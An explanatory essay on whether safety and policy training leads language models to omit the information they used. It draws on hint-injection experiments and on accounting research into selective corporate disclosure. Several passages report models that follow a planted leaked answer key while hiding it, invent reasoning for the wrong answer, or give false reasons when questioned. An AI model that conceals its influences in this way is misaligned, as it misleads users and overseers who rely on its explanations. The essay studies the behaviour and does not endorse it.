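# How safety and policy training can make language models selective about disclosing the information they use

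## What it means for a model to disclose the information it used

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, base their answers on what they learned in training and on the material they are given, such as a question, instructions, a document or a web page. They can also explain their answers, but their explanations do not always mention what influenced those answers. Developers train these models under rules about what they may say, so the omissions may follow a pattern.

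Suppose a model correctly answers A to a multiple-choice question in anatomy. Someone then asks the same question, but adds a line in front saying that unauthorized access to the answer key database has shown that the correct answer is C. The model now answers C and supports it with a paragraph of anatomy, without mentioning the leaked key. A reader who saw only this second answer would take it for the model's own judgement.

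The case is a composite, but researchers have observed each part of it. The line about the answer key comes from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which gave hints of this kind to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported a similar case in 2025. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a question, switched to C after researchers planted that answer in what looked like the question's metadata, and wrote out its reasoning without mentioning the metadata. Anthropic compares this to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam and leaves the note out when showing the working.

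### Use, disclosure and selective disclosure

A model uses a piece of information when that information changes its answer, which can be tested by asking the same question with and without it. Young ran each question once without the hint and once with it, at settings that remove most of the randomness, and counted the hint as used only if the answer changed to the option the hint named. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, account for the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. They take one answer with the item present, then draw four more without it. If the original answer agrees with the item and at most one of the four does, they call the item influential. If three or four agree with it, the model would probably have given the same answer anyway, so they don't count the item. If two agree, they drop the case as ambiguous.

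This behavioural test misses some kinds of influence. A leaked answer key counts as unused if it only confirms the answer the model would have given anyway, and a suggestion counts as unused if it prompts the model to correct it.

A model discloses a piece of information when it writes, somewhere its reader can see, that it used that information. Someone has to read the text and decide how generously to count disclosure, because rerunning the question can't establish it. Young tried two methods on the same 10,276 cases. The first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The second had a single model judge every case on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The first method found disclosure in 82.6% of cases and the second in 69.7%. Word searches can mislead because a text can mention a hint without relying on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought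 Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that the hint may appear only in a final check of an answer the model reached by other means.

Neither measurement can stand in for the other. A model that credited its user's suggestion in every single answer would never omit an influence, and would tell the user nothing. GPT-5 mini came fairly close to this in the tests that Zhou and colleagues ran: it credited the user's suggestion in 71% of the answers that depended on it and in 65% of those that did not. They therefore count false credit as an error alongside omission, and score a model by its balanced accuracy:

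balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential items credited + share of non-influential items left uncredited)

Always crediting, never crediting and tossing a coin all come out at 0.50.

Selective disclosure is a comparison between two disclosure rates. It means that the chance of disclosure depends on how sensitive the information is, when its effect on the answer is equal. The direction that worries people is

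P(disclosed | used, sensitive) < P(disclosed | used, harmless).

Comparing how many times a model mentions each kind of information can hide selective disclosure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a leaked answer key attached and another 100 with a professor's opinion attached. It follows the key 60 times and mentions it in 15 of those answers, and it follows the professor 30 times and mentions him in 15. The counts are equal, but the model discloses the key in 25% of the answers that follow it and the professor's opinion in 50%. A model that disclosed a quarter of everything it used, whatever the kind, would be secretive but not selective. Even the difference between 25% and 50% would be weak evidence of selectivity if the key overturned answers the model gave consistently while the professor's opinion only changed answers it was already unsure of,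 which is why the definition requires the two to have equal effect.

### Where disclosure can happen, and who sees it

A reasoning model writes out a long reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, before its answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace, but hardly anyone outside the company can read the trace of a large commercial model. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer Claude models they have to request it. OpenAI does not show the reasoning text to developers who build on its models. A mention of the leaked key in the trace may therefore reach only the company's own monitoring, and a passing mention may be left out of the summary.

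*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why companies withhold raw reasoning traces. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers have, however, shared raw traces under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

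The visible answer is the text addressed to the user and the only account most users will read, but it can differ from the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) sorts answers that followed a misleading hint into four groups, according to whether hint-related words appear in both the trace and the answer, only in the trace, only in the answer, or in neither. The trace-only group was the largest, at a little over half, and answer-only cases hardly ever occurred. Openness in the trace also doesn't necessarily carry over to the answer. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influences in its trace, its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the trace but stayed at 0.50 in the final answers.

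A suspicious user can also ask the model directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in the reasoning trace telling the model to leave out the most obvious name. Across 50 such lists, the name was usually missing. When the researchers asked why, most replies gave explanations unrelated to the planted sentence, such as that the list aimed to cover diverse fields.

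A model's reply to a follow-up question is weak evidence about what happened earlier, partly because the model may no longer have its reasoning trace. OpenAI notes that its models from before GPT-5.6 do not, by default, carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next one. When the follow-up arrived, such a model would still have the leaked key in its context, but not its earlier reasoning. Policy can also limit what the reply reveals. Anthropic warns developers that several of its newer models may refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

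Citations are the remaining place where a model can disclose what it used. When a model searches the web, the reader sees links next to the claims they support. OpenAI's *Web search*, the guide to its search tool, requires companies to display these links prominently. Developers can also request a separate field that lists every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Neither list shows which pages changed the answer, so finding that out still requires a removal test.

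### How developers train a model to follow rules about what it says

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Part of this further training, called policy training, rewards the model for following content restrictions, which are rules about what it may say. The main kind is safety training, which aims to keep models from helping with weapons, crime or self-harm.

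Suppose a rule forbids the assistant from repeating private medical details. In supervised fine-tuning, writers produce example answers that follow the rule, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers of its own, graders score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model to predict the scores and do most of the grading. Developers use written rules throughout this process. Human graders consult a policy document to decide what to mark down, and developers can also give the document to a grading model or train the assistant on the text of the rules. All 12 models in Young's *Lie to Me* went through some form of reinforcement learning,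 and the paper lists supervised fine-tuning for four of them as well.

Graders score only the text they read. A grader who marks down every mention of a medical record gives the same reward to a model that ignored the record and one that relied on it without mentioning it, because the grader cannot tell them apart.

A model may also fail to disclose information it used for reasons other than training. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company deploying a model places before the user's first message. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when someone deletes it. It can still lead a model to use information without disclosing it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models told to keep a word secret wrote stories in which another model could detect the word's influence. Another possible cause is an outside filter, which is separate software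 that checks text entering or leaving the model and blocks some of it. OpenAI's sample code for developers includes a branch for responses that the content filter has interrupted. Such a filter could cut off a response before the sentence that credits a source reaches the user.

These causes all look the same to the user. Telling them apart requires running the model without the system prompt, running it without the filter, and comparing versions from before and after the training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that silently override their task, includes runs with and without a system prompt. Removing the prompt barely changed the pattern of reasoning in Claude and GPT-4o, which suggests that the prompt was not the cause. For DeepSeek-V3, the share of traces in which the model argued that its source was misinformation and then departed from it rose from 5.3% to 14.6%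 without the prompt, so the prompt had apparently been suppressing this behaviour.

### Withheld content, withheld provenance and false reasons

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant has been given an internal incident report about hinge failures on a ladder, along with an instruction not to reveal internal reports. A customer asks whether the ladder is safe for roof work. The model would say yes if it didn't have the report, but the report changes its answer, and the answer can change in quite different ways.

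The model may write that it can't discuss the ladder's safety, which withholds the content, so the customer learns nothing about the hinge. It may instead write that the customer should stay off the roof because the hinge can fail, without saying where that information came from. This discloses the content but omits its provenance. Or it may advise against the ladder because it is too short for most roofs. That reason is false even if the ladder is too short, because its length didn't change the answer.

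These can combine. For example, "I have no information about that product" is false and also withholds the content. The assistant could instead say that an internal report exists, that it may not share the report, and that the report is why it recommends another ladder. That keeps the details confidential and fully discloses the use. A rule against revealing content does not, as written, require a model to hide that the content influenced its answer, but a model trained on the rule may disclose neither.

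Mixing these up leads to misreading the evidence. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests in which models had access to protected records about third parties. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the trace but not in the answer. These replies broke the confidentiality rule by including the information in the trace. The rule required the answer to leave it out, so it would be wrong to score the replies as failures of disclosure.

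The answer-key experiments give clearer examples of the other two. One question in Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* concerned diabetic patients and urinary catheters, and came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Step-3.5-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, cited "the provided answer key" but did not say that the key was stolen. DeepSeek-R1 defended the same wrong option with an argument about dilute urine that did not appear in its trace. Among the models that omitted most, the most common pattern was to answer with a single letter and no reasons, which hides the source but makes no false claim about it.

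*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its general classification of misleading output. It separates claims about where information came from from claims about reasoning, and says either kind can mislead through fabrication, omission, or true statements framed misleadingly. "The provided answer key" falls under the last. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission, so the field's standard tools are weakest on the behaviour at issue here.

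### The comparison with accounting

Interpreting a model's silence about a leaked key is similar to a problem accounting researchers have studied for decades, which is how to tell when a company manager's silence signals bad news. Managers know more about their business than shareholders do, and within limits they choose what to report. The comparison is weak in one obvious way, since managers have motives and a model may have none. No known study has fully tested it.

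There are three competing views of why models omit information they used and whether they should. The first is that models learn to omit sensitive material because graders mark down answers that mention it. The second is that omission is a by-product of training for short, clean, correct answers, with no special role for sensitive content. If the first view is right, models should omit sensitive items more often than harmless ones with the same effect on the answer, whereas under the second they should omit both about equally often. The third view is that some omissions are proper, as when an assistant keeps a patient's record out of its reply, so a count of omissions means little until someone has judged which of them were wrong.

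## What accounting research found about selective reporting by companies

A listed company's annual report contains financial statements and text that managers write more or less as they please, such as the chairman's statement or the letter to shareholders. In a survey of 100 UK companies, such text filled 57% of the annual report in 2000, up from 45% in 1996. Auditors check the financial statements but at most read the rest for consistency, so managers can decide which facts to mention, where to put them and what to blame for a bad year.

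Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2007), in *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives*, reviewed research on how managers use their freedom over the text of company reports and found two opposing schools. One holds that managers use the text to tell investors things the accounts leave out. In this view, managers gain nothing by slanting a report, because investors see through it and mark down the share price. The other school holds that managers use the text for impression management, which means shaping a report so that readers think better of its author than they would with full information. This works only if some investors are fooled, at least for a while.

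Most researchers had assumed, without testing it, either that managers were informing readers or that they were managing readers' impressions. Researchers in the United States tended to assume the first, and those elsewhere the second. Merkl-Davies and Brennan counted only eight studies that could effectively distinguish between the two.

Some studies examined what happened after companies released information. Lang and Lundholm compared 41 US companies that were about to sell new shares with 41 that were not. Before the sale, the first group published far more optimistic statements and slightly fewer pessimistic ones. Companies that had sharply increased their disclosure had larger price falls when they announced the sale, which suggests that investors saw the extra disclosure as hype. Matsumoto and colleagues studied earnings conference calls, in which managers present quarterly results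 and take questions from financial analysts. Share prices rose with the managers' optimism and fell again once the analysts voiced doubts. When analysts did not share the optimism, later results did not support it either.

### Seven ways to slant a report

Merkl-Davies and Brennan sort impression management techniques into seven strategies. Five of them have plausible counterparts in how a language model describes its sources.

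Managers can make bad news hard to read. In *Accounting Narratives and Impression Management*, Brennan and Merkl-Davies compare passages from two chairmen's statements of 2002, using a 100-point scale on which higher scores mean easier text. The housebuilder Barratt reported record profits in short words and sentences, and its passage scores 69. The Alumasc Group's explanation of disappointing profits at a diecasting unit scores 18. A model would do something similar if it mentioned a leaked answer key once, in the middle of a very long reasoning trace.

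Rhetoric is the use of persuasive wording. For example, one Hong Kong company told its shareholders that orders for HK$31,400 million of aircraft and equipment "clearly show" its confidence in the city's future. Wording can also make a source sound more respectable than it is, as when a stolen answer key was called "the provided answer key".

The third strategy, which accountants call thematic manipulation, is to give good news more room than bad news, or to leave the bad news out. In a letter to shareholders shortly before the company collapsed, Enron's managers called 2000 "a success by any measure" and reported gains in each of its four main businesses. This strategy is the closest match to selective disclosure by language models, because a model that credits a textbook but doesn't mention a leaked answer key is choosing which influences to report, much as a manager chooses which results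 to report.

Companies can also emphasize information through its layout and position. Managers fighting off a hostile takeover gave some of their appeals to shareholders much more visual prominence than others, and repeated the words "don't let". In Baird and Zelin's experiment with 92 business students, the students relied most on whatever came first in a company president's letter. A language model does something similar when it mentions an influence in its reasoning trace but not in its visible answer.

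Two strategies concern numbers. Managers can pick a flattering comparison or a flattering profit figure. Cassar studied Australian companies that published graphs of their share performance and found that 87% had beaten the comparison they chose to show. Enron announced a "record" net income of $1.3 billion that does not appear in its audited income statement. The figure came from an unaudited line that left out "items impacting comparability". Another company had ten audited profit figures to choose from and put the second largest in its press release, perhaps because that one had grown by 19.2% and the largest by only 16.8%. A model's account of its sources contains no performance figures, so neither strategy applies to it, but a model reporting how well its own code did in tests could use both.

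The last strategy is attribution, in which managers take credit for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones. Clatworthy and Jones found this in the statements of 100 UK chairmen, whether the company was improving or declining. Managers typically blame recession, exchange rates or the weather, and credit new products or cost-cutting. Taking credit in this way closely resembles a model's output when it supports a leaked answer with new arguments, which presents the answer as the result of the model's reasoning when it came from elsewhere.

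Merkl-Davies and Brennan found good evidence that managers use slanted comparisons, flattering profit figures and self-serving attribution, and some evidence that they use visual emphasis. The evidence on reading ease, rhetoric and theme was inconclusive. For example, five studies had linked poor results to harder text, and six had found no link. Two of the three best-documented strategies are therefore irrelevant to a model's account of its sources, and the evidence is mixed for the strategy that most resembles selective disclosure, even among people with a motive to use it. Merkl-Davies and Brennan suggest that the evidence is stronger for earnings because investors look at earnings first, which makes those figures the most worth manipulating, and because the studies of earnings mostly used press releases, which reach investors sooner than annual reports do. The evidence on theme was also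 stronger when companies were about to sell shares. If this explanation is right, slanting depends on what the author stands to gain from a particular reader at a particular time.

### Four explanations of the same slant

Researchers can agree that a report is slanted but disagree about why. Brennan and Merkl-Davies describe four perspectives, each with its own name for the behaviour.

Researchers who take an economic perspective call selective reporting *reporting bias*. In their view, managers slant reports to mislead shareholders when they expect to gain more than they lose, for example because they hold share options. Economists have built formal models of withholding information on this assumption. Researchers who take a psychological perspective call the behaviour *self-serving bias*. People who expect others to judge them tend to take credit for their successes and deny responsibility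 for their failures, and they may believe what they say. Either explanation could apply to a chairman who blames a poor year on the weather.

The sociological perspective focuses on a company's standing in society. Researchers who take it use the term *symbolic management* for when a company appears to meet public expectations, whether or not it does. After a scandal, the company may apologise and replace an executive so that people judge the scandal separately from the company as a whole. Or it may advertise its commitment to equal opportunities while doing the opposite. Critical researchers use the term *ideological bias* and study how language in reports makes the interests of powerful people look natural or necessary, as Prasad and Mir did with letters to shareholders from the heads of US oil companies in the 1970s and 1980s.

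Of the four perspectives, only the economic one assumes that companies calculate what they gain by misleading readers. The conduct described by the other three can be deliberate, and symbolic management often is, but those explanations hold even if nobody makes that calculation. Someone who doubts that language models calculate in this way therefore has reason to reject only the economic explanation when comparing models with companies.

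Intent is hard to establish from the text alone. Two of the better studies, by Staw and colleagues (1983) and Abrahamson and Park (1994), checked whether managers who had presented their company in a flattering way later sold their own shares, as they would if they expected the truth to come out. Both found evidence that they did. This supports the economic reading for those companies, but the same test can't be used on language models because they don't own shares.

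### Ninety-three chairmen's statements

In *Impression management and retrospective sense-making in corporate narratives*, Merkl-Davies, Brennan and McLeay (2011) tried to distinguish three things managers might be doing when they describe their company's performance. Managers might present a picture they do not believe, which the researchers call self-presentational dissimulation. They might present an accurate but favourable picture. Or they might engage in retrospective sense-making, which means looking back at events and assigning causes to them to form a coherent account. A chairman who explains a loss at great length, for example, may be trying to mislead readers or trying to understand the loss.

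They took the chairmen's statements from the 2002 annual reports of 93 UK companies, 31 each from the consumer, technology and industrial sectors, with large and small companies in each. A computer program counted certain kinds of words. Psychologists had found that people who lie tend to write less, refer less to themselves and to others, use more emotional words of both kinds, and use fewer words that mark complex thought, such as "because" and "know". The authors combined these signs into one score:

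dissimulation = positive emotion + negative emotion − length − self-reference − reference to others − complex thought

Each term is the distance from the sample average, in standard deviations. The authors then tested whether companies with bad results scored higher, allowing for size and sector. They defined bad results in four ways: a loss, a fall in earnings, sales growth below the sector's average, and longer-term growth below the sector's average.

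The researchers concluded that the chairmen's statements were consistent with the accounts. The statements contained about four times as many positive as negative emotion words, but chairmen with bad results used more negative words under all four definitions of bad results, and fewer positive words under two. Under three of the definitions, they also used more words of complex thought, which fits sense-making and is the opposite of what lying would predict. Sense-making also predicts longer statements from companies with bad results, because bad results should take more explaining, but companies that outgrew their sector wrote the longer statements.

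The evidence against dissimulation is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Under one definition of poor performance, sales growth below the sector's average, the poor performers scored significantly higher for dissimulation. Under another, longer-term growth, the printed results for dissimulation are identical to those for document length, evidently by mistake, so they aren't evidence either way. Under the other two definitions, poor performance clearly made no difference to the score.

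The method also has a problem, which Merkl-Davies and colleagues partly acknowledge. It comes from experiments on individuals who were lying, whereas a management team usually writes a company's report. It also uses the same words as evidence for rival explanations, treating infrequent use of words like "because" as a sign of deception and frequent use as a sign of sense-making. But a complicated business would also lead to frequent use, and in this sample technology and industrial companies used these words more than consumer companies did, regardless of their results. A model's explanation of an answer it took from a hint is similarly hard to interpret, since it may be an attempt to make sense of the answer afterwards.

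### Looking for concealment in the wording

The idea that managers write less clearly when they have something to hide is known as the obfuscation hypothesis. Early tests of it were small, because researchers had to score the text by hand. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, had a program do the scoring and applied it to 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. He measured their length and their Fog index, a standard formula for reading difficulty:

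Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The result is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and a score of 18 or more counts as unreadable. The average report scored 19.4, compared with 15.2 for editorials in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Li (2008), the published version, repeats the finding that companies with lower earnings filed reports that were longer and harder to read. The difference in difficulty was tiny. With size, age, volatility and other characteristics held constant, reports from profitable companies scored 0.16 points lower on reading difficulty than those from companies with losses, or about a sixth of a school year. They were also about 17% shorter. Knowing a company's earnings barely improved Li's predictions of how difficult its report would be.

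Li noted that the effect might be weak because a manager gains little by burying a bad result in difficult prose when the accounts in the same report show it. Managers have more reason to conceal things the accounts do not show, such as whether this year's profit will last. Li found a stronger relationship here, with profits less likely to persist at companies whose reports were harder to read. Someone looking for concealment in a model might likewise look at information the reader cannot get elsewhere.

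Company reports may still be hard to read for innocent reasons. In his *Discussion* of Li's paper, Bloomfield (2008) considered several explanations other than obfuscation, including that bad news is more complicated and takes more words to explain. Siano and Wysocki counted the numbers in the sections of US filings where managers discuss their results, and attributed much of what earlier researchers had found about readability to how many numbers a text contains. If they are right, some of the apparent obfuscation came from applying a readability formula designed for ordinary prose to text with many numbers.

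Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate obfuscation from complexity that the subject requires. They used earnings calls because managers and analysts discuss the same business there, but only the managers have results to defend. If the analysts also use complicated language, the subject is probably complicated. They therefore treated the part of the managers' complexity that tracks the analysts' as information, and the rest as obfuscation. According to Arnold (2018), who summarised the study for the CFA Institute, they applied this method to 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011. Investors' knowledge of the company was more equal where the information part was larger, and less equal where the obfuscation part was larger. At median values, obfuscation was associated with a fall of as much as 12% in liquidity, the ease with which investors can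 trade the shares.

This improves on counting syllables because the analysts supply an estimate of how complicated a straightforward discussion of the same company would be. The estimate is not perfectly neutral. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, research by Suslava found that managers' euphemisms in these calls significantly delay investors' reaction to bad news, but that analysts also use euphemisms to soften hard questions and improve their chances of an answer.

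Other researchers used a point of comparison other than the analysts. In 2012, Larcker and Zakolyukina looked for wording that distinguished calls about accounts the company later had to correct. In 2021, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina studied non-answers, the replies in which a manager does not provide what an analyst asked for. Because a single call contains many questions, they could compare the same manager's replies across topics, and they found that questions about products were more likely to draw a non-answer. This design is the closest in this literature to a test of selective disclosure in a model, because the speaker stays the same while the sensitivity of the subject changes. One important difference is that an analyst usually knows when a manager has not answered, whereas a user gets no sign that a model relied on a leaked key without mentioning it.

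### What a neutral report would contain

Two more decades of research have not settled the argument. In *Impression management in financial and sustainability reporting*, Ramassa, Bonollo and Ferrari (2026) reviewed 92 articles. They describe impression management as pervasive, but say that findings on its link with company performance are mixed and that researchers need better ways to measure deceptive intent. Their selection probably favours research that suspects managers of misleading investors. They searched for terms such as "impression management" and "tone management", which researchers who think managers are informing investors have less reason to use, and their sample includes no articles from the journals that published the papers by Li and by Bushee and colleagues.

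Leung and colleagues studied companies in Hong Kong whose annual reports contained hardly any discussion. These companies were performing badly, had a higher risk of financial distress, and did even worse the following year, so their silence was informative. Fisher and colleagues found little sign that large companies in Australia and New Zealand manipulated the tone of their reports. The type of text, such as a chairman's statement or a note to the accounts, best explained its tone. Someone comparing language models could easily mistake a difference in format for a difference in candour if the comparison mixed short answers with long explanations.

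Graphs are the one part of a company report for which researchers can calculate an exact neutral version, so they can measure distortion without guessing at the designer's motives. Suppose sales rise from £100 million to £110 million and the first column of a bar chart is 5 cm high. The last column should be 5.5 cm high. If the company draws it at 6.6 cm, it has overstated the height by 20%. Ramassa and colleagues give 2.5% as the recommended threshold for a material distortion on this measure.

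Text has no fixed standard against which to measure selective reporting. Guillamon-Saorin examined 172 press releases from British and Spanish companies and found 1,109 figures that the companies had compared with something, usually the year before. Of these, 1,020, or 92%, were good news. That percentage alone doesn't prove selection, because if 92% of the figures in the companies' accounts had improved, choosing figures at random would have given about the same result. It is evidence of selection only to the extent that the accounts contained a larger share of bad news than the press releases did, so she also had to take the companies' performance into account.

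When a model leaves out most of the leaked answer keys it uses, researchers likewise need to compare that with how often it mentions harmless information that affects its answers as much. Accounting researchers have to estimate their benchmarks from analysts' questions, later corrections or the company's accounts, because they cannot rerun a company's year with different news. With a model, researchers can ask the same question again and change only the source of the information.

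## The view that training makes silence pay

According to the first view, a model doesn't mention a leaked answer key because graders marked down similar mentions during training. The best support for this view comes from disclosure theory, the branch of economics that studies when people reveal private information. Although the theory began with a proof that people shouldn't benefit from staying silent, later economists found conditions under which they do. Training under content restrictions seems to meet several of these conditions.

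### Why silence should not pay

Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Each student can show employers a transcript or say nothing. Nobody can forge a transcript, and employers know that every student has one. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University lecture notes, Smith uses this example to explain why practically every student ends up showing the transcript.

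If at first only students with a GPA of 3.8 or more show their transcripts, the silent students range from 2.0 to 3.8, and employers expect a silent student to have about 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then look better by showing the transcript. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 have a reason to show theirs too. The next two rounds lower the average to about 2.23 and 2.11, and each further round halves its distance from 2.0. In the end, only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from showing the transcript.

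Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Employers value a silent student at the average of the silent group. If grades in that group vary, its best student is above the average and would gain by revealing their grade, so the group cannot stay silent.

The result requires neither a disclosure law nor an honest sender, because readers' suspicion is enough to make the sender disclose. If it held for language models, omissions would disappear without anyone forbidding them. A reader who saw an unsourced answer would assume the worst about where it came from, so the model would do better by naming even a fairly dubious source.

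But the argument holds only if readers know that the sender has the information and take silence as a sign that the information is unfavorable. Disclosure must also be impossible to fake and impose no burden on the sender, and the sender must benefit whenever readers think more favorably of its information. The sender can benefit from staying silent if any of these conditions fails.

### Readers who trust silence too much

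In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction in the laboratory. In their game, a sender decided whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete.

The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers, however, were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

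The grade example shows how much a little trust can matter. If all employers assumed that silent students had the average grade of 3.0, everyone below 3.0 would keep quiet, and the silent students would actually average 2.5. Now suppose only a quarter of employers are this trusting, the rest are fully sceptical, and students care about the average of all employers' guesses. Students below 2.4, a fifth of the total, still gain by staying silent.

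The finding about feedback matters for training. A receiver who repeatedly learns what silent senders were hiding can become more suspicious, but a grader who never learns which answers relied on a leaked key doesn't get that feedback, even after scoring thousands of answers.

### What happens when disclosure has a cost

Silence can be worthwhile even when readers aren't gullible. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling also stops early if disclosure has a cost, such as a fee for verifying the figures or the harm done when competitors read them.

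Suppose a company's value, x, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and disclosing it costs c. A company that discloses ends up with x − c. If all companies below some threshold stay silent, their average value is half the threshold, and that is what investors will pay for them. A company exactly at the disclosure threshold does equally well either way, so

x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

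With a disclosure cost of c = 0.1, companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent. A company worth 0.15 would keep 0.05 by disclosing but gets 0.10 by staying silent. A company worth 0.30 keeps 0.20 by disclosing, so it discloses. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company discloses.

Investors in this model are right on average, since they pay 0.10 for silent companies whose average value is 0.10, but they can't tell a company worth 0.19 from one worth 0.01. More suspicion wouldn't help them, because companies may now stay silent even when their news isn't terrible, if it isn't good enough to cover the cost of disclosing it.

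Smith considers costs the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information. For example, companies often black out passages in contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Another example is the non-answers that Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina found in earnings calls, where managers sometimes refused to give amounts, places or dates. In both cases, readers can at least see that something is missing.

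### What happens when readers are unsure what the sender knows

Two years later Ronald Dye published a model in which readers can't tell whether a manager has news. Disclosure is free, but a manager has news only with probability q, and a manager without news can't prove it. Some silent managers therefore have nothing to report, while others are hiding bad news.

With values again spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share 1 − q of managers know nothing, and their companies are worth ½ on average. A further share qx know that their company is worth less than the threshold x. Those companies are worth x/2 on average. Investors pay the average across both groups, and at the threshold this equals the company's own value:

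x = [(1 − q) × ½ + qx × x/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx]

Solving for x gives

x = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q.

With q = 0.75 the threshold is ⅓. A quarter of all managers know nothing, and another quarter are hiding a value below ⅓. The first group's companies are worth ½ on average and the second group's ⅙, so investors pay ⅓ for any silent company. A manager whose company is worth 0.1 can get more than three times its value by staying silent, because investors can't tell him from a manager who has no news.

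In *Module 4*, course slides from Duke University, Xu Jiang describes this as investors giving silence the benefit of the doubt. Even if 99% of managers have news, the threshold is about 0.09, so a 1% chance that a manager has none protects the worst 9% of companies. The protection shrinks as investors become surer that the manager has news. Jiang infers that companies will disclose more bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, and after bad news has come out elsewhere, such as from a competitor in the same industry.

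Readers may still be in doubt after the sender discloses something. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Shaofei Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it accepts outside investors. The fund can leave out the early part of its trading record, and investors don't know when the trading began, so even a long record may omit earlier losses. A language model that credits a textbook leaves its reader in the same position, because the reader doesn't know how many other things influenced the answer.

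Disclosure costs and doubt about whether the manager has news together raise the disclosure threshold more than either does alone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that includes both. With a cost of 0.1 and a 75% chance that the manager has news, the equation gives a threshold of about 0.44, compared with 0.2 for the cost alone and 0.33 for the doubt alone.

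### When bad news comes out anyway

Both of the older models predict that no manager ever discloses news below the threshold. Real managers do so often. Bertomeu and colleagues explain this by letting the cost of disclosure vary from case to case, in a way that the manager can see and investors can't. A manager discloses when

x − c ≥ P,

where P is the price investors pay for a silent company.

The cost of disclosing can be negative, such as when silence would expose the company to a lawsuit. Suppose P is 0.2 and a company is worth only 0.1. It stays silent if the cost is 0.1, but discloses if the cost is −0.15, because 0.1 + 0.15 is more than 0.2. Companies therefore disclose bad news when disclosing it is cheap or hiding it is dangerous.

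The earlier results are special cases of this rule. A cost that is always zero leads to unravelling, and a fixed positive cost leads to Verrecchia's threshold. Dye's model corresponds to a cost of zero for some managers and an infinite cost for others, since a manager with no news, like one facing an infinite cost, never discloses.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 observations, each covering one company in one year. They recorded whether managers had forecast the next year's earnings, and compared actual earnings with analysts' expectations. Their estimates imply that managers issue a forecast about 30% of the time when earnings will fall one standard deviation below analysts' expectations, and about 38% of the time when earnings will exceed them by the same amount. Managers favour good news, but a fixed threshold would have produced a much larger difference. The estimates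 also imply that the cost of disclosure is negative in about a third of cases.

A disclosure cost does not always keep people silent, either. Bertomeu and colleagues show that if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, readers may judge silence so harshly that a moderate cost is no longer enough to justify it. A grader who thought an unexplained answer might conceal something catastrophic could similarly discourage a model from staying silent.

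If training penalizes mentioning some sources more than others, as disclosure hurts companies more in some cases than in others, a model should mention some of the leaked keys it uses and omit others. The first view would then predict that models disclose sensitive information less often, and a few answers that do disclose it would not refute that view.

### From the share price to the grader's score

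Economists built these models to explain companies, so applying them to training is an inference. The grader corresponds to the investors, because the training algorithm responds to the grader's score. The penalty for mentioning restricted material corresponds to the disclosure cost. Like Dye's investors, a grader who doesn't know what influenced an answer can't tell whether the language model lacked the information or withheld it.

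An invented example shows how this could produce selective disclosure. Suppose graders add 0.1 to an answer's score when it names a source, because sourced answers look more helpful, and subtract 1 when they flag it for breaking a content rule. They flag 2% of answers that name a neutral source, such as a textbook, and 30% of answers that name a restricted one, such as a patient's record.

On average, mentioning a neutral source raises the score by 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, while mentioning a restricted source lowers it by 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.20. Leaving out either source changes nothing. Given enough training, the model will mention neutral sources and omit restricted ones, even though graders let 70% of the restricted mentions pass.

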